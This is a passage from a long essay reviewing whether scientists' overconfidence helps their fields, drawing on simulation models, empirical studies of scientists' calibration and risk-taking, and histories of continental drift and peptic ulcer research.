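Counting the people on each approach wouldn't distinguish these cases, but the researchers would respond differently if circumstances changed. If five more people took up B, researchers who were only dividing up the tasks would go back to A, and the others would probably stay. New evidence against B would quickly sway researchers whose priors merely differ, but would sway those with strong priors slowly.

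Overrating one's own research program and giving too much weight to private evidence are overconfidence by definition. A strong prior is overconfidence only if the person's experience doesn't justify it. People who divide up tasks or start from different priors aren't necessarily making a mistake.

The clearest model of people who overweight private evidence comes from economics. In *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, Bernardo and Welch (2001) asked why overconfident people persist when their mistakes harm them so much. The other main models mostly rely on something other than overweighting private evidence.

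| Model | What keeps people on different approaches |
|---|---|
| Kitcher; Strevens | Agreement about the odds, with credit dividing the tasks |
| Kummerfeld and Zollman; Thoma | Different tasks, through random exploration or a taste for new ground |
| Muldoon and Weisberg | Limited views of the field and, in some versions, differing estimates |
| Zollman | Differing priors, which can be weak or strong |
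| Gabriel and O'Connor | Differing priors, and rejection of some of their colleagues' results but never their own |
| Bergerot and colleagues | Inflated estimates of the option an agent has been choosing |
| Bernardo and Welch | Too much weight on private evidence |

When people praise overconfident scientists, they usually mean scientists who overestimate their own program's chances. Bergerot and colleagues' model is the only one of these with agents much like that, and its biased agents usually benefited from their bias.

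### How Zollman's scientists come to overrate their methods

*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, explains that in models like Zollman's, the computer draws each scientist's opinions at random. Each scientist then picks the method she happens to rate higher. Zollman didn't build any scientist to favor her own program.

This is enough to make her too hopeful. Her estimates of the two methods average 50%, but the higher of two such random estimates averages about 64% and the lower about 36%. Since both methods succeed about half the time, the typical scientist starts out 14 percentage points too optimistic about the method she uses and 14 points too pessimistic about the other. The same can happen to anyone who picks the best-looking of several uncertain options. A researcher who chooses the most promising of her ten ideas will probably overrate it unless she allows for this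 effect, even if she isn't biased toward her own ideas.

These averages are the same however strong the priors are. Stronger priors only make the error fade more slowly.

### Separating belief from pursuit

If disagreement helps only by spreading experiments across methods, it should stop mattering once something else spreads them out. Justin and colleagues tested this by giving simulated scientists separate rules for what to believe and what to work on. Groups of 3 to 12 scientists chose between two methods, one that succeeds in 50.1% of trials and one that succeeds in 50%, and all scientists saw every result. Steadfast scientists ignored their colleagues' opinions, while conciliatory ones replaced their own estimates with the group's average after every round.

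When each scientist worked on the method she rated higher, the steadfast groups did significantly better. The conciliatory scientists always had the same estimates, so they all tested the same method and were easily misled by early bad luck.

Justin and colleagues then had each scientist test the method she rated lower in 0.5% of rounds, chosen at random. The conciliatory groups now did as well as the steadfast ones. Over 10,000 rounds, even this low rate gives a group of ten about half a million trials of whichever method it currently thinks is worse.

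Under a third rule, scientists waited before switching to a method that looked better. Steadfast groups still had an advantage when the wait was 10 rounds. When it was 50 rounds, steadfast groups of ten settled on the better method 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for conciliatory groups. Longer waits narrowed the gap further.

The steadfast scientists in this simulation update on every result they see. They ignore only their colleagues' opinions, which are based entirely on shared data and random priors. It is therefore hard to see what they are doing wrong, although Justin and colleagues present the result as a possible example of irrational individuals forming a successful group. That interpretation relies on the view that a rational person moves toward equally competent colleagues who disagree with her.

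Disagreement can also be purely harmful. In an earlier simulation by Igor Douven, which Justin and colleagues reproduced, agents who averaged their opinions with those of like-minded colleagues took longer to get near the truth but ended up closer to it than agents who kept to themselves. As in Assaad's simulation, the agents kept receiving evidence whatever they believed, so their disagreements couldn't lead anyone to a neglected experiment.

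### Overconfident people in a herd

Bernardo and Welch model information cascades like the ones in the marble experiments. Their model is a better case for overconfidence because the overconfident people in it actually misjudge the evidence, and other people learn as a result.

Suppose people choose between two options, one after another. Each person has a private clue that points to the better option 60% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own clue.

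Ann chooses first and follows her clue. If Ben's clue agrees with Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied, so he follows his own clue. Their choices therefore reveal both clues. There is a 36% chance that both clues are right, a 16% chance that both are wrong, and a 48% chance that they differ. If they differ, they cancel out and the next person is in the same position as Ann.

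If Ann and Ben agree, Carla should copy them even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Nobody can infer her clue from her choice, so the next person is in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after that. The herd is wrong with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. A thousand people who choose this way do only a little better than one person with a single clue, who is wrong 40% of the time. If 101 of them had shown one another their clues, the majority of the clues would have been right about 98% of the time.

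Suppose that one person in ten wrongly believes that her own clue is right 90% of the time, but judges everyone else's clues correctly. A herd based on two clues is right 69% of the time. The overconfident person thinks her clue is better than that, so she follows it, and her choice reveals it to everyone after her. If other people know who the overconfident ones are, they can use these choices as new evidence, and a few choices that go against a mistaken herd can break it up.

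The overconfident people keep revealing their clues until one option is ahead by six, and then even they join the herd. The odds that a single clue is right are 1.5 to 1, so in a large enough group, the chance that the wrong option gets six ahead first is 1/(1 + 1.5^6), or about 8%. A minority of overconfident people therefore reduces the risk of a permanent mistake from 31% to 8%.

Overconfident people are themselves worse off for this. When one of them goes against an option that is five clues ahead, she thinks she has a 54% chance of being right, but her actual chance is 16%. In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people make more mistakes and so die more often. The best proportion of overconfident people balances what the group learns from them against how many of them it loses. That proportion depends on the size of the group, how overconfident they are and how accurate private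 information is. Someone only slightly overconfident would not help the group in the example, because she would follow the herd unless she thought her clue was right more than 69% of the time.

Scientists publish much of their evidence, so they are less prone to this kind of herding than people who see only one another's choices. But they don't publish everything. A chemist may avoid a method because it failed her three times, and if she never wrote up those failures, her colleagues will see only which method she uses. The model fits best where researchers rely on experience that is hard to share and choose research programs partly by watching what other good researchers choose.

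### Cheaper ways to disagree

Ann and the others could solve their problem by announcing their clues. Scientists might do something similar, using a distinction from Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay on epistemic modesty. A person's impression is how likely a claim seems from her own reading of the evidence. Her all-things-considered credence also takes into account what other well-informed people think. Suppose a biologist's impression is that a hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true, but most equally qualified colleagues give it 10%. She might settle on 20% all things considered and still tell her colleagues about the 60%. They would learn what an overconfident colleague's choice would have revealed, and she wouldn't have to believe anything unreasonable.

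This solves the problem of hidden information, but scientists who share the same all-things-considered credences may still crowd onto one approach. Carlos Santana simulated scientists he calls mules, who deliberately favor theories that fewer people are working on. A mule divides her credence in each theory by the logarithm of the number of researchers already on it and endorses the theory with the highest score. If she gives a theory with 20 researchers a 50% chance and one with 3 researchers a 30% chance, the scores are about 0.17 and 0.27, so she endorses the less likely theory. She would reconsider if the evidence changed or that theory became crowded.

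Santana argues that science can get at least some of the benefits of stubbornness in other ways, with fewer drawbacks. For example, researchers tend to know most about work that resembles their own, which may keep a field divided without anyone being stubborn on purpose. He also concludes that stubbornness, if valuable, still involves a willingness to change one's mind. In his model, as in others, stubbornness mattered little on easy problems.

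Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, found a way to preserve variety that doesn't require scientists to prefer unpopular approaches. She compared two communities of 100 agents searching for good solutions to a complicated problem with over a million possible solutions. Agents tried to improve their solutions through small changes, and from time to time they looked at their neighbors' solutions. In one community they copied the best solution they could see, and in the other they copied a random solution that was better than their own.

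The community that always copied the best solution did better at first, but the other one ended up with better solutions. Its members spread out over several good solutions and had time to find out how far each could be improved. None of Wu's agents is overconfident, because they all know exactly how good each solution currently is. They also never switch to a worse one.

The strategy worked for every combination of settings when agents did some independent work between rounds of copying. It was less reliable when they copied in every round, because agents might abandon a solution before any of them had developed it.

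Wu's strategy has a free-rider problem like the one in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model. In mixed communities, agents who always copied the best solution did better early on, and everyone ended up with the same solution. Wu suggests that some scientists might adopt the more exploratory strategy because they enjoy playing with new ideas, and that credit or funding might encourage others.

Scientists may also disagree because they want different things. In the nineteenth century, Justus von Liebig developed a model of photosynthesis because he wanted to improve crops, while Adolf Baeyer developed another to explain the role of formaldehyde. *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) simulates communities whose members judge the same approaches by different but legitimate standards. These communities could do better than ones with shared standards,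 even if only about 30% of the judgments were open to disagreement.

This worked only if everyone communicated with everyone else and reported the approaches they had tried and rejected. An approach that was useless to one scientist could then be what another needed. When scientists reported only their favorite approaches, they lost much of the benefit, because a colleague with different standards would usually have no use for those favorites. An overconfident scientist who thinks no one would be interested in her rejected approaches would be a bad colleague in such a community.

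Michelini and Osorio measured success by how satisfied scientists were by their own standards, so a community that stayed permanently divided could count as successful. That measure makes sense when scientists want models of photosynthesis for different purposes, but less sense when they all want to know whether one treatment works better than another. The diverse communities were also slower, doing worse than communities with shared standards for roughly the first 30 to 40 of the simulation's 150 steps.

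According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a group eventually agrees on a better solution if it maintains a variety of solutions for longer, by any means. Only two of the eight kinds of mechanism the paper lists resemble overconfidence: reluctance to adopt other people's solutions and distrust of people outside one's group.

Distrust can harm the people who hold it while helping others, as overconfidence does in Bernardo and Welch's model. In an earlier simulation by Wu, which the review describes, a dominant group ignored everything a marginalized group found, while the marginalized group learned from both groups. The dominant group kept exploring longer because it had less evidence. The marginalized group benefited from this exploration and was more likely to reach the right answer than it would have been without the bias,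 while the dominant group was less likely to.

The benefits of these mechanisms don't simply add up, as Zollman found when he combined strong priors with sparse networks. A field whose members have different training and standards and little contact with one another may therefore gain nothing from overconfidence, even if it would help a more uniform field. The principle also assumes that people can compare solutions directly and agree on which is better. Where they can't, variety may just lead to a stalemate.

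### Can people work for years on something they doubt?

The best argument for overconfidence over these substitutes is psychological. A real scientist may not be able to keep working on an unlikely theory for years if she thinks she will probably fail, whereas a simulated one will work on it for 10,000 rounds if programmed to.

*Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who accepted that some kinds of inquiry might work best if investigators had "irrationally high levels of confidence" in different pet hypotheses, but added that this wouldn't make their confidence any more rational. Catherine Elgin, whose view the paper defends, thinks we should ask what scientists accept rather than what they believe, because they can't choose their beliefs. To accept a claim, in her sense, is to be willing to use it as a premise in reasoning or as a basis for action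 in inquiry. A paleontologist who gave up every claim that competent colleagues dispute would have very little left to reason with. He can keep using a disputed claim while looking for evidence against it.

Will Fleisher proposes a similar attitude, which he calls endorsement. *How to Endorse Conciliationism* describes it as committed advocacy of one's theory, distinct from both belief and credence. A researcher could therefore defend in print a theory she thinks is probably false. *A Defense of Endorsement* suggests that this attitude can be more resilient than belief, and that it leaves more room for both courage and humility. If so, endorsement might sustain a researcher through years of bad results just as well as overconfidence would.

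Fleisher (2019) argues in *Endorsement and assertion* that endorsing a theory isn't deceptive. He distinguishes assertions that advocate a theory from assertions that add to the information a field shares. One of his examples is Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist who has argued in papers and interviews that people domesticated dogs twice. Colleagues who know the debate can treat such a claim as advocacy, but a newspaper reader may well think that scientists have established it. Endorsement is therefore safest when researchers also say how likely they think their theory is.

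*Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* reports experiments by Nemeth and colleagues (2001) in which groups with a genuine dissenter did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Nemeth and colleagues speculated that people who have heard a devil's advocate may feel that they have considered the alternatives, and so become surer of their original view. The finding is a problem for any plan to get variety by assigning people to argue for things they don't believe. But a genuine dissenter needn't be overconfident. She may just have a different prior or know something the others don't. The experiments also concerned group discussions, which tell us little about whether someone can work on an unlikely theory for ten years.

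The psychological argument is weaker than it looks, because working on something that will probably fail is normal in some fields. If no approach to a problem has more than a 10% chance of success, every calibrated researcher working on it expects to fail. She can still have good reasons to continue, such as the value of a solution or the skills and papers she will gain. Staying with her own program becomes harder to justify when a colleague's looks clearly better and she could easily join it. Overconfidence then gives her a reason to stay by making her own program look better than it is.

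Overconfidence also requires less knowledge than its substitutes. A mule has to know how many people are working on each theory, and Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that scientists usually know this. According to *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, the strongest objection to Elgin is similarly that hardly any scientist can tell whether her own persistence will help her field. The paper replies that requiring scientists to know this would be too demanding. An overconfident scientist doesn't need this knowledge, because she already thinks her approach is the best one. For the same reason, she won't notice when enough other people have joined her that her field would do better if she worked on something else.

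## Are scientists overconfident in their own hypotheses, and does it lead them to take risks?

The case for useful overconfidence assumes that scientists believe in their own hypotheses more than the evidence warrants, and that this leads some of them to do work they would otherwise have avoided. Researchers have studied both claims, but nearly always separately. Other things can also look like overconfidence. A scientist who stays with one theory for thirty years may be overconfident, but she may also be right, or have no training in anything else.

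### The Apollo scientists

*On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* reports on Mitroff's interviews with more than 40 scientists who worked on the Apollo lunar missions. He interviewed each of them four times over three years, between Moon landings. Many had taken positions on the Moon's origin before astronauts brought back any rocks, so he could ask who held on to a theory once the rocks arrived.

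He asked the scientists which colleagues were most committed to their pet hypotheses and least likely to let the Apollo data change their minds. Three names came up over and over. The scientists then rated these three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten scales. They saw the three as highly creative and aggressive, and as more biased than the others. They also saw almost no change in the three men's positions over the three years. They rated the colleague they thought most typical of the program as precise and specialized, but neither creative nor unimaginative. They saw themselves as flexible and fairly impartial.

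Nearly all of them laughed at the idea of a disinterested scientist, and several defended commitment for much the same reasons the philosophers gave. One said that without it nobody would have the energy to persist through difficulties, which in the lunar program included a lot of bureaucracy. Another wanted both sides of the evidence to have advocates, because otherwise many arguments would never be heard.

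This is good evidence that some scientists are very committed and that their colleagues can value them for it, even while finding them infuriating. It's much weaker evidence about overconfidence. The link between commitment and creativity rests on three people, and raters may have called them creative because they were famous for bold theories. Mitroff also repeatedly asked the scientists how probable they thought the rival hypotheses were, which comes close to measuring credence. But he used the answers to measure how much their beliefs had changed, which doesn't tell us whether those beliefs were accurate.

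One of the scientists gave another reason for caution: "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in." He thought nobody listened to neutral statements, so some of what his colleagues took for overconfidence may have been exaggeration to get attention. This resembles what Will Fleisher calls endorsement, which lets a researcher advocate a theory without believing it.

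### Results that people want to believe

Experiments offer better control than interviews. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports two studies of how scientists judge research that agrees or disagrees with what they already think. The first used 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. The second was a postal survey about extrasensory perception (ESP), meaning supposed abilities such as telepathy.

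The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes the survey. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and about 74 (38%) of the parapsychologists and 39 (30%) of the skeptics replied. Most of them rated an invented but realistic ESP experiment. Versions of the experiment differed in whether the methods were good or poor and whether they found evidence of ESP.

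In both studies, scientists rated research higher when it agreed with them. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger prior beliefs, and larger for general judgments of quality than for specific technical ones. The skeptics were slightly more biased than the parapsychologists, who were defending the unpopular theory, although the difference fell short of statistical significance.

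Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, summarizes Koehler's explanation that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly if they like its conclusion, and become skeptical only when they don't. Kaplan saw the same habit in ten students who had taken a statistics course. They looked for flaws in the design of an ESP experiment, whose results nearly all of them found hard to believe, but none mentioned the design of two medical studies with more plausible results.

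Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, tested the effect on 711 psychologists. Each psychologist rated an invented abstract about predicting 40 kinds of behavior, such as drinking alcohol, from either astrology or the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The main predictors successfully predicted 15 of the 40 behaviors in some versions and only two in others, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The quality of the methods also varied, with 187 subjects in the best version and 27 in the worst. The psychologists tended to rate the astrological research as better when it failed than when it succeeded.

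They may not have been making a mistake, because two people can apply Bayes's law correctly and still disagree sharply about the quality of the same experiment if they started with different beliefs. Suppose half of all ESP experiments are sound and half have a hidden flaw. A sound experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time if ESP is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, while a flawed one gives a positive result half the time either way. After a positive result, a reader who gave ESP a 1% chance should think the experiment only about 10% likely to be sound, while a reader who gave ESP a 90% chance should think it 62% likely.

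These experiments show that scientists' beliefs affect how they judge evidence, but not that the scientists were overconfident in those beliefs to begin with. Psychologists, for example, have excellent reasons to doubt astrology. Most of the raters also had no hypothesis of their own at stake.

The same tendency can narrow a field when scientists decide what gets published. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to judge manuscripts with identical experimental procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective. The damage may partly even out if a journal's reviewers come from every camp, but if most of them hold the dominant view, their bias will keep competing theories out of print.

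### Error bars that are too short

Physicists publish their uncertainty as a number, so others can later check it against better measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, did this for measurements and recommended values of fundamental constants, and found that physicists consistently understated their errors. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a 98% confidence interval, where only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, 7% to 57% fell outside, with a median of 14%.

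If the errors followed a bell curve, a miss rate of 7% means the error bars should have been about 1.3 times as long, and a rate of 14% means about 1.6 times. That is a real mistake, but much smaller than the ones people make in the quizzes that Moore and Healy describe.

Measurements of the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, have a worse record. *Non-Gaussian Error Distribution of Hubble Constant Measurements* analyzed 461 of them and suggested roughly doubling their error bars. If so, a result that misses by three published error bars misses by only one and a half corrected ones, and misses at least that large should happen 13% of the time rather than 0.3%.

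*Hubble tensions* (2022) attributes much of the underestimation of errors before about 2000 to astronomers' methods. They usually estimated their errors instead of comparing independent methods, and usually ignored systematic errors, which push every measurement in the same direction. But some later measurements also differ from the average of 163 published values by more than their error bars can plausibly explain. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) warns against assuming that astronomers have solved the problem, since the leading specialists of the 1970s were also convinced that their measurements were correct.

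This work measures one form of overconfidence, overprecision, and the evidence for it is strong. It's less clear that the physicists were attached to their own results. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* notes that short error bars don't necessarily mean the experimenter was biased. Someone who doesn't account for an unknown source of error will understate her uncertainty even if she doesn't care what the answer is.

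Overprecise physicists can also be conformists. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later results crept upward over many years instead of jumping to the right value. *Hubble tensions* quotes Richard Feynman's explanation that physicists looked for a mistake when their number was far above Millikan's, and looked less hard when it was close. In another case that Henrion and Fischhoff examined, physicists expected a ratio to equal one, and their measurements clustered around one so tightly that this had only a 1 in 200 chance of happening. The physicists in these examples trusted an accepted answer too much. More confidence in their own measurements might have helped, but only if they had also become more willing to disagree with everyone else.

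### Predicting acceptance and changing one's mind

The most direct comparison of scientists' expectations with outcomes is in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?* (2022). Rastogi and colleagues asked people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, how likely each paper was to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted only about 25% of papers. Authors invited to review for the conference were better calibrated than those who weren't, perhaps because reviewers see how often papers are rejected.

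This is overestimation, the kind of overconfidence the argument mostly depends on. But authors were predicting reviewers' decisions, not whether their ideas were right. Rastogi and colleagues found that co-authors who ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution disagreed about a third of the time, and that authors' rankings differed from the conference's decisions about as often. An author could therefore judge her paper accurately and still greatly overestimate its chance of acceptance.

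We also can't tell from the predictions whether optimism changed what anyone worked on, because an author who is equally overoptimistic about all her projects will choose the same one she would have chosen otherwise.

In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence that scientists don't stubbornly defend their views. They asked psychologists how strongly they believed in various published effects, before and after four large projects tried to replicate them. The psychologists changed their minds in the direction of the new evidence, by about as much as they had predicted they would. Those with a personal investment in an effect didn't update noticeably less than others, and people didn't become more critical of the replications when the results were unwelcome.

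The psychologists did update less than they should have under a Bayesian model, if they trusted the replications. This is a kind of stubbornness, but it wasn't limited to favorite theories, since they were also slow to become more confident when a replication succeeded. General caution like this would delay agreement in a field, much as a strong prior does in Zollman's model, but it wouldn't make anyone prefer her own program. Some of it may have been reasonable, since a psychologist might doubt that a replication had reproduced the original conditions.

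### Why most scientists stay close to home

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015) found that scientists rarely pursue risky ideas, though we might expect them to do so often if many overrated their chances. The study analyzed millions of abstracts from biomedicine and chemistry, and treated two chemicals as connected once a paper had discussed them together. A paper could introduce a new chemical, connect two known ones for the first time, or return to a connection already studied. Most papers returned to a studied connection, and the riskiest strategies were rare.

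Innovative papers got more citations on average, but Foster and colleagues concluded that the extra reward didn't make up for the risk of having nothing to publish. For example, suppose a conservative project has a 90% chance of leading to a paper with 10 citations, and a novel one has a 50% chance of leading to a paper with 15. The projects' expected citations are 9 and 7.5, so a calibrated scientist who wants citations will choose the conservative project. A scientist who thinks the novel project has a 70% chance expects 10.5 citations from it and will choose the novel one.

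So overconfidence could explain why scientists take these risks, but Foster and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that winners of major prizes had pursued unusual strategies more often than other scientists, and suggested that people sometimes gamble on extraordinary success. A scientist might knowingly accept fewer citations on average for a small chance at a prize. The analysis covers what scientists published, not what they believed, so it can't distinguish those who knowingly gambled from those who misjudged the odds.

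Scientists have another good reason to stay close to their earlier work: papers farther from it are less likely to be highly cited. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analyzed about 26 million papers. They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers farthest from it.

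Scientists who change direction might be those whose old work was going badly, so Hill and colleagues also looked at scientists whom outside events had pushed or pulled into new areas, such as COVID-19 research, and found a penalty there too. The penalty appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

A researcher who refuses to leave a struggling program may therefore be well calibrated. Suppose she thinks a rival approach is twice as promising as her own, but she would be only a third as likely to do important work on it. If she cares about her own results, she should stay. To others, she would look the same as someone who couldn't admit that the rival was better.

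The penalty measures impact for the average paper, so it doesn't settle whether a field would benefit if more people moved. A newcomer's papers may get few citations and still give established researchers a useful idea. The penalty does make persistence poor evidence of overconfidence, and it means scientists may crowd onto the best-looking approach less than they do in models where switching carries no penalty.

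### Planck's funerals

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth usually wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, rather than because it convinces those opponents. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." If he was right, committed scientists can hold a field back for decades.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared their small fields with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, her collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while scientists who had never worked with her published about 8% more. Many of these scientists were newcomers who drew on different earlier research, and their additional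 papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

The drop among collaborators suggests that a champion can keep one approach going, as the defenders of stubbornness would expect, but the rise among everyone else suggests that her presence also kept other approaches out. Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so direct control over publication and money can't explain most of the effect. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in her own field. They also found that outsiders were less likely to enter the field when the star's collaborators still had a strong hold on it.

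The stars may not have been overconfident. They may have judged their programs accurately and discouraged competition by being very good. But the finding is a problem for the assumption, made in most of the simulations, that a researcher who persists with one approach leaves her colleagues free to try others. Even a modest star might discourage them, though a very overconfident graduate student probably wouldn't.

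### What nobody has measured

Testing the whole argument would require data on both how confident scientists are and what they choose to work on. Existing studies have data on only one of these or on neither.

| Research | What it measured | Overconfidence? | Choice of work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitroff | Commitment, as colleagues saw it | No | No |
| Koehler; Hergovich and colleagues; Mahoney | Bias in judging results | No | No |
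| Henrion and Fischhoff | Published errors against later values | Yes, overprecision | No |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Predicted against actual acceptance | Yes, overestimation | No |
| McDiarmid and colleagues | Belief change against a Bayesian model | No, but slow updating | No |
| Foster and colleagues | Novelty and its rewards | No | Yes |
| Hill and colleagues | The cost of changing direction | No | Yes |
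| Azoulay and colleagues | Who enters a field after a star dies | No | Yes |

None of these studies shows that miscalibrated scientists choose neglected approaches more often than calibrated ones do, or that a field explores more widely because it has such scientists. Even if overconfident people tend to go into research, as the public-good argument predicts, they might all go into the same popular area.

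A researcher could test whether overconfidence leads scientists to take risks by asking them to estimate the chances of several possible projects before they choose one, and then following the projects for years. She would then check whether those who overrated their chances had picked less crowded topics, allowing for differences in skill, salary and taste for risk. Testing whether this helps the scientific community would be harder, because she would have to compare whole fields that differed in overconfidence but were otherwise much alike.

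## When has scientific stubbornness paid, and when has it wasted years?

Without such comparisons, people who defend stubborn scientists usually point to famous ones who turned out to be right. How much a case proves, whether the scientist was right or wrong, depends on what the evidence favored at the time, who held out and why, what finally settled the matter, and what was lost through the delay or the effort.

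### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. *On the origin of continents* (2026), in the magazine Works in Progress, sets out his evidence. The coasts of Brazil and Africa fit together, and their rock formations roughly line up. Glaciers had once crossed parts of South America, Africa, India and Australia that are now much too warm for them. Identical fossils turned up on continents thousands of miles apart. Geologists explained these fossils with land bridges that had vanished without a trace.

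Wegener's account of how continents move was much weaker. He thought they plowed through the ocean floor, driven by tides and the Earth's spin, and geologists rightly objected that this was impossible. He also relied on measurements that put Greenland's drift away from Europe at ten meters a year, hundreds of times faster than continents really move. The geologist Philip Lake complained in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause," in a review that INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* reproduces.

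But even if Wegener's mechanism was impossible, continents could still move by another one. Alexander du Toit went to South America to compare its rocks with those of his native South Africa, and published the similarities in 1927. A year later the geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the continents carried them along, which is close to what geologists now believe. So by 1928 there was some reason to doubt the geophysical arguments that Kitcher thinks made du Toit's persistence look irrational.

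*The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) says that American earth scientists were united against continental drift and even called it unscientific, while Europeans were more receptive. Many historians think a 1926 symposium turned the Americans against it. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, and argues that the papers attacking Wegener there did not give good grounds for ruling out every theory of moving continents. Drift's supporters had often worked in the Southern Hemisphere or on several continents. The historian Henry Frankel, cited in Works in Progress, thought that geologists of the time mostly trusted the rocks and people they knew, so those whose local rocks posed no puzzle could easily dismiss drift.

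In *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that geology benefited from this split, even though biases produced it. She argues that the evidence could show only that both theories deserved work, so biases determined who worked on which. For example, Holmes had field experience in the Southern Hemisphere, and he liked drift partly because it offered a way for heat from radioactivity, his specialty, to escape the Earth. His 1944 textbook argued for drift, and the young British geologists who later did much of the decisive work had studied it. Solomon calls such influences "decision vectors" because they push a scientist in some direction without being good or bad in themselves.

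This is a good argument against requiring every scientist to be impartial. It's a weaker argument for overconfidence, because someone who has spent years studying South African rocks has evidence that a geologist in Ohio lacks, and may be right to trust it. Solomon also doesn't claim that biases usually divide effort well. She thinks biases in genetics so heavily favored the view that genes in the nucleus control the cell that the field was slow to accept Barbara McClintock's work on how genes affect one another, and lost some of Tracy Sonneborn's work on inheritance outside the nucleus.

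Solomon also concludes in her book that a theory of good science shouldn't discourage these influences on individual scientists at all. Rolin and Wray (2008) point out in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* that this would follow only if the influences always helped, and Solomon herself says they sometimes don't.

New data settled the question of continental drift. In the 1950s, geologists learned to measure the weak magnetism that old rocks keep from the time they cooled, and its directions made sense if the continents had moved. Meanwhile, the US Navy wanted magnetic maps for its submarines and was paying for nearly 90% of academic oceanography. Surveys found magnetic stripes on the seafloor. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the stripes as molten rock that filled the gap between separating plates and recorded each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. Lawrence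 Morley had the same idea that year but couldn't get it published. By 1970 almost all geologists agreed that the continents had moved.

It's hard to say how much du Toit and Holmes contributed to the acceptance of continental drift. Works in Progress describes two nearly independent discoveries, one by believers in drift and one by geophysicists who found the magnetic stripes on the seafloor while looking for something else. If the geophysicists would have found the stripes anyway, the believers may have saved their field only a few years. They contributed more than that if Holmes's textbook prepared people to understand the stripes, as Solomon's account suggests.

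Their persistence did little harm either way, since there were few of them and they did useful field work. Wegener himself suffered more. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* says that he couldn't get a professorship at any German university because of the abuse his theory attracted, and that Graz in Austria finally hired him in 1924.

The majority's stubbornness probably delayed geology more, because for decades people collected fossils, earthquake records and maps of mountain ranges with no theory to connect them. Some opponents of continental drift changed their minds once the data came in. Xavier Le Pichon, whose results had at first seemed to count against drift, later helped build the theory of plate tectonics. Harold Jeffreys, whose calculations had done much to discredit drift, rejected it until he died in 1989.

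### Peptic ulcers

Zollman used peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, to motivate his model. In his account, doctors had two competing explanations from the 1870s on, bacteria and stomach acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but his stain was poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium now known to be the main cause of ulcers. Work on bacteria largely stopped until Robin Warren saw them in a patient's stomach in 1979 and he and Barry Marshall took up the idea. Zollman thought the individual scientists had behaved reasonably, but that more steadfast believers in bacteria might have run their own studies.

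Doctors seem to have largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis about a decade before Palmer supposedly refuted it. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, whereas 145 contained the letters "acid".

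They had several reasons. Early in the century Edward Rosenow had blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and he recommended removing these surgically. Others couldn't reproduce his results, and the operations were dangerous. From the 1940s, surgeons had good results from cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. Ulcers also became so common among soldiers during the Second World War that stress looked like a cause. Many doctors came to think that ulcers had several causes at once, so they weren't choosing between two methods as Zollman's simulated scientists do.

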